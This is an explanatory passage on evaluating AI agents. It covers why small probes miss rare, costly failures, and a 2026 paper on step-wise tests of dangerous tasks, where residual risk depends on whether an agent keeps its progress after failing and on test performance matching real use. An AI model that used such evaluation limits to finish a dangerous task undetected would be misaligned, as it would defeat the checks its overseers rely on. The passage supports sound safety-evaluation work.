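A small probe can miss the failures that cause the largest average losses. If an agent makes a $100 mistake on 5% of runs, the average loss is $5 a run. If it makes a $100,000 mistake on one run in 1,000, the average loss is $100 a run. A probe of 40 tasks run twice would almost certainly reveal the $100 mistake, but would have only a 7.7% chance of revealing the $100,000 one. Rare failures also become likely with repeated use. An agent that causes damage on 1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs.

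*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent several times at each one. Even if every attempt in the test fails, the remaining risk that the agent could complete the task depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If a task has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is 1.8%.

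Suppose a tester records ten failures and no successes at each of the four steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, at 97.5% confidence, an agent that loses all progress when it fails could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. An agent that keeps its progress could make only 10. Both figures also depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than in the test, even after learning from earlier attempts, and the test can't check this.
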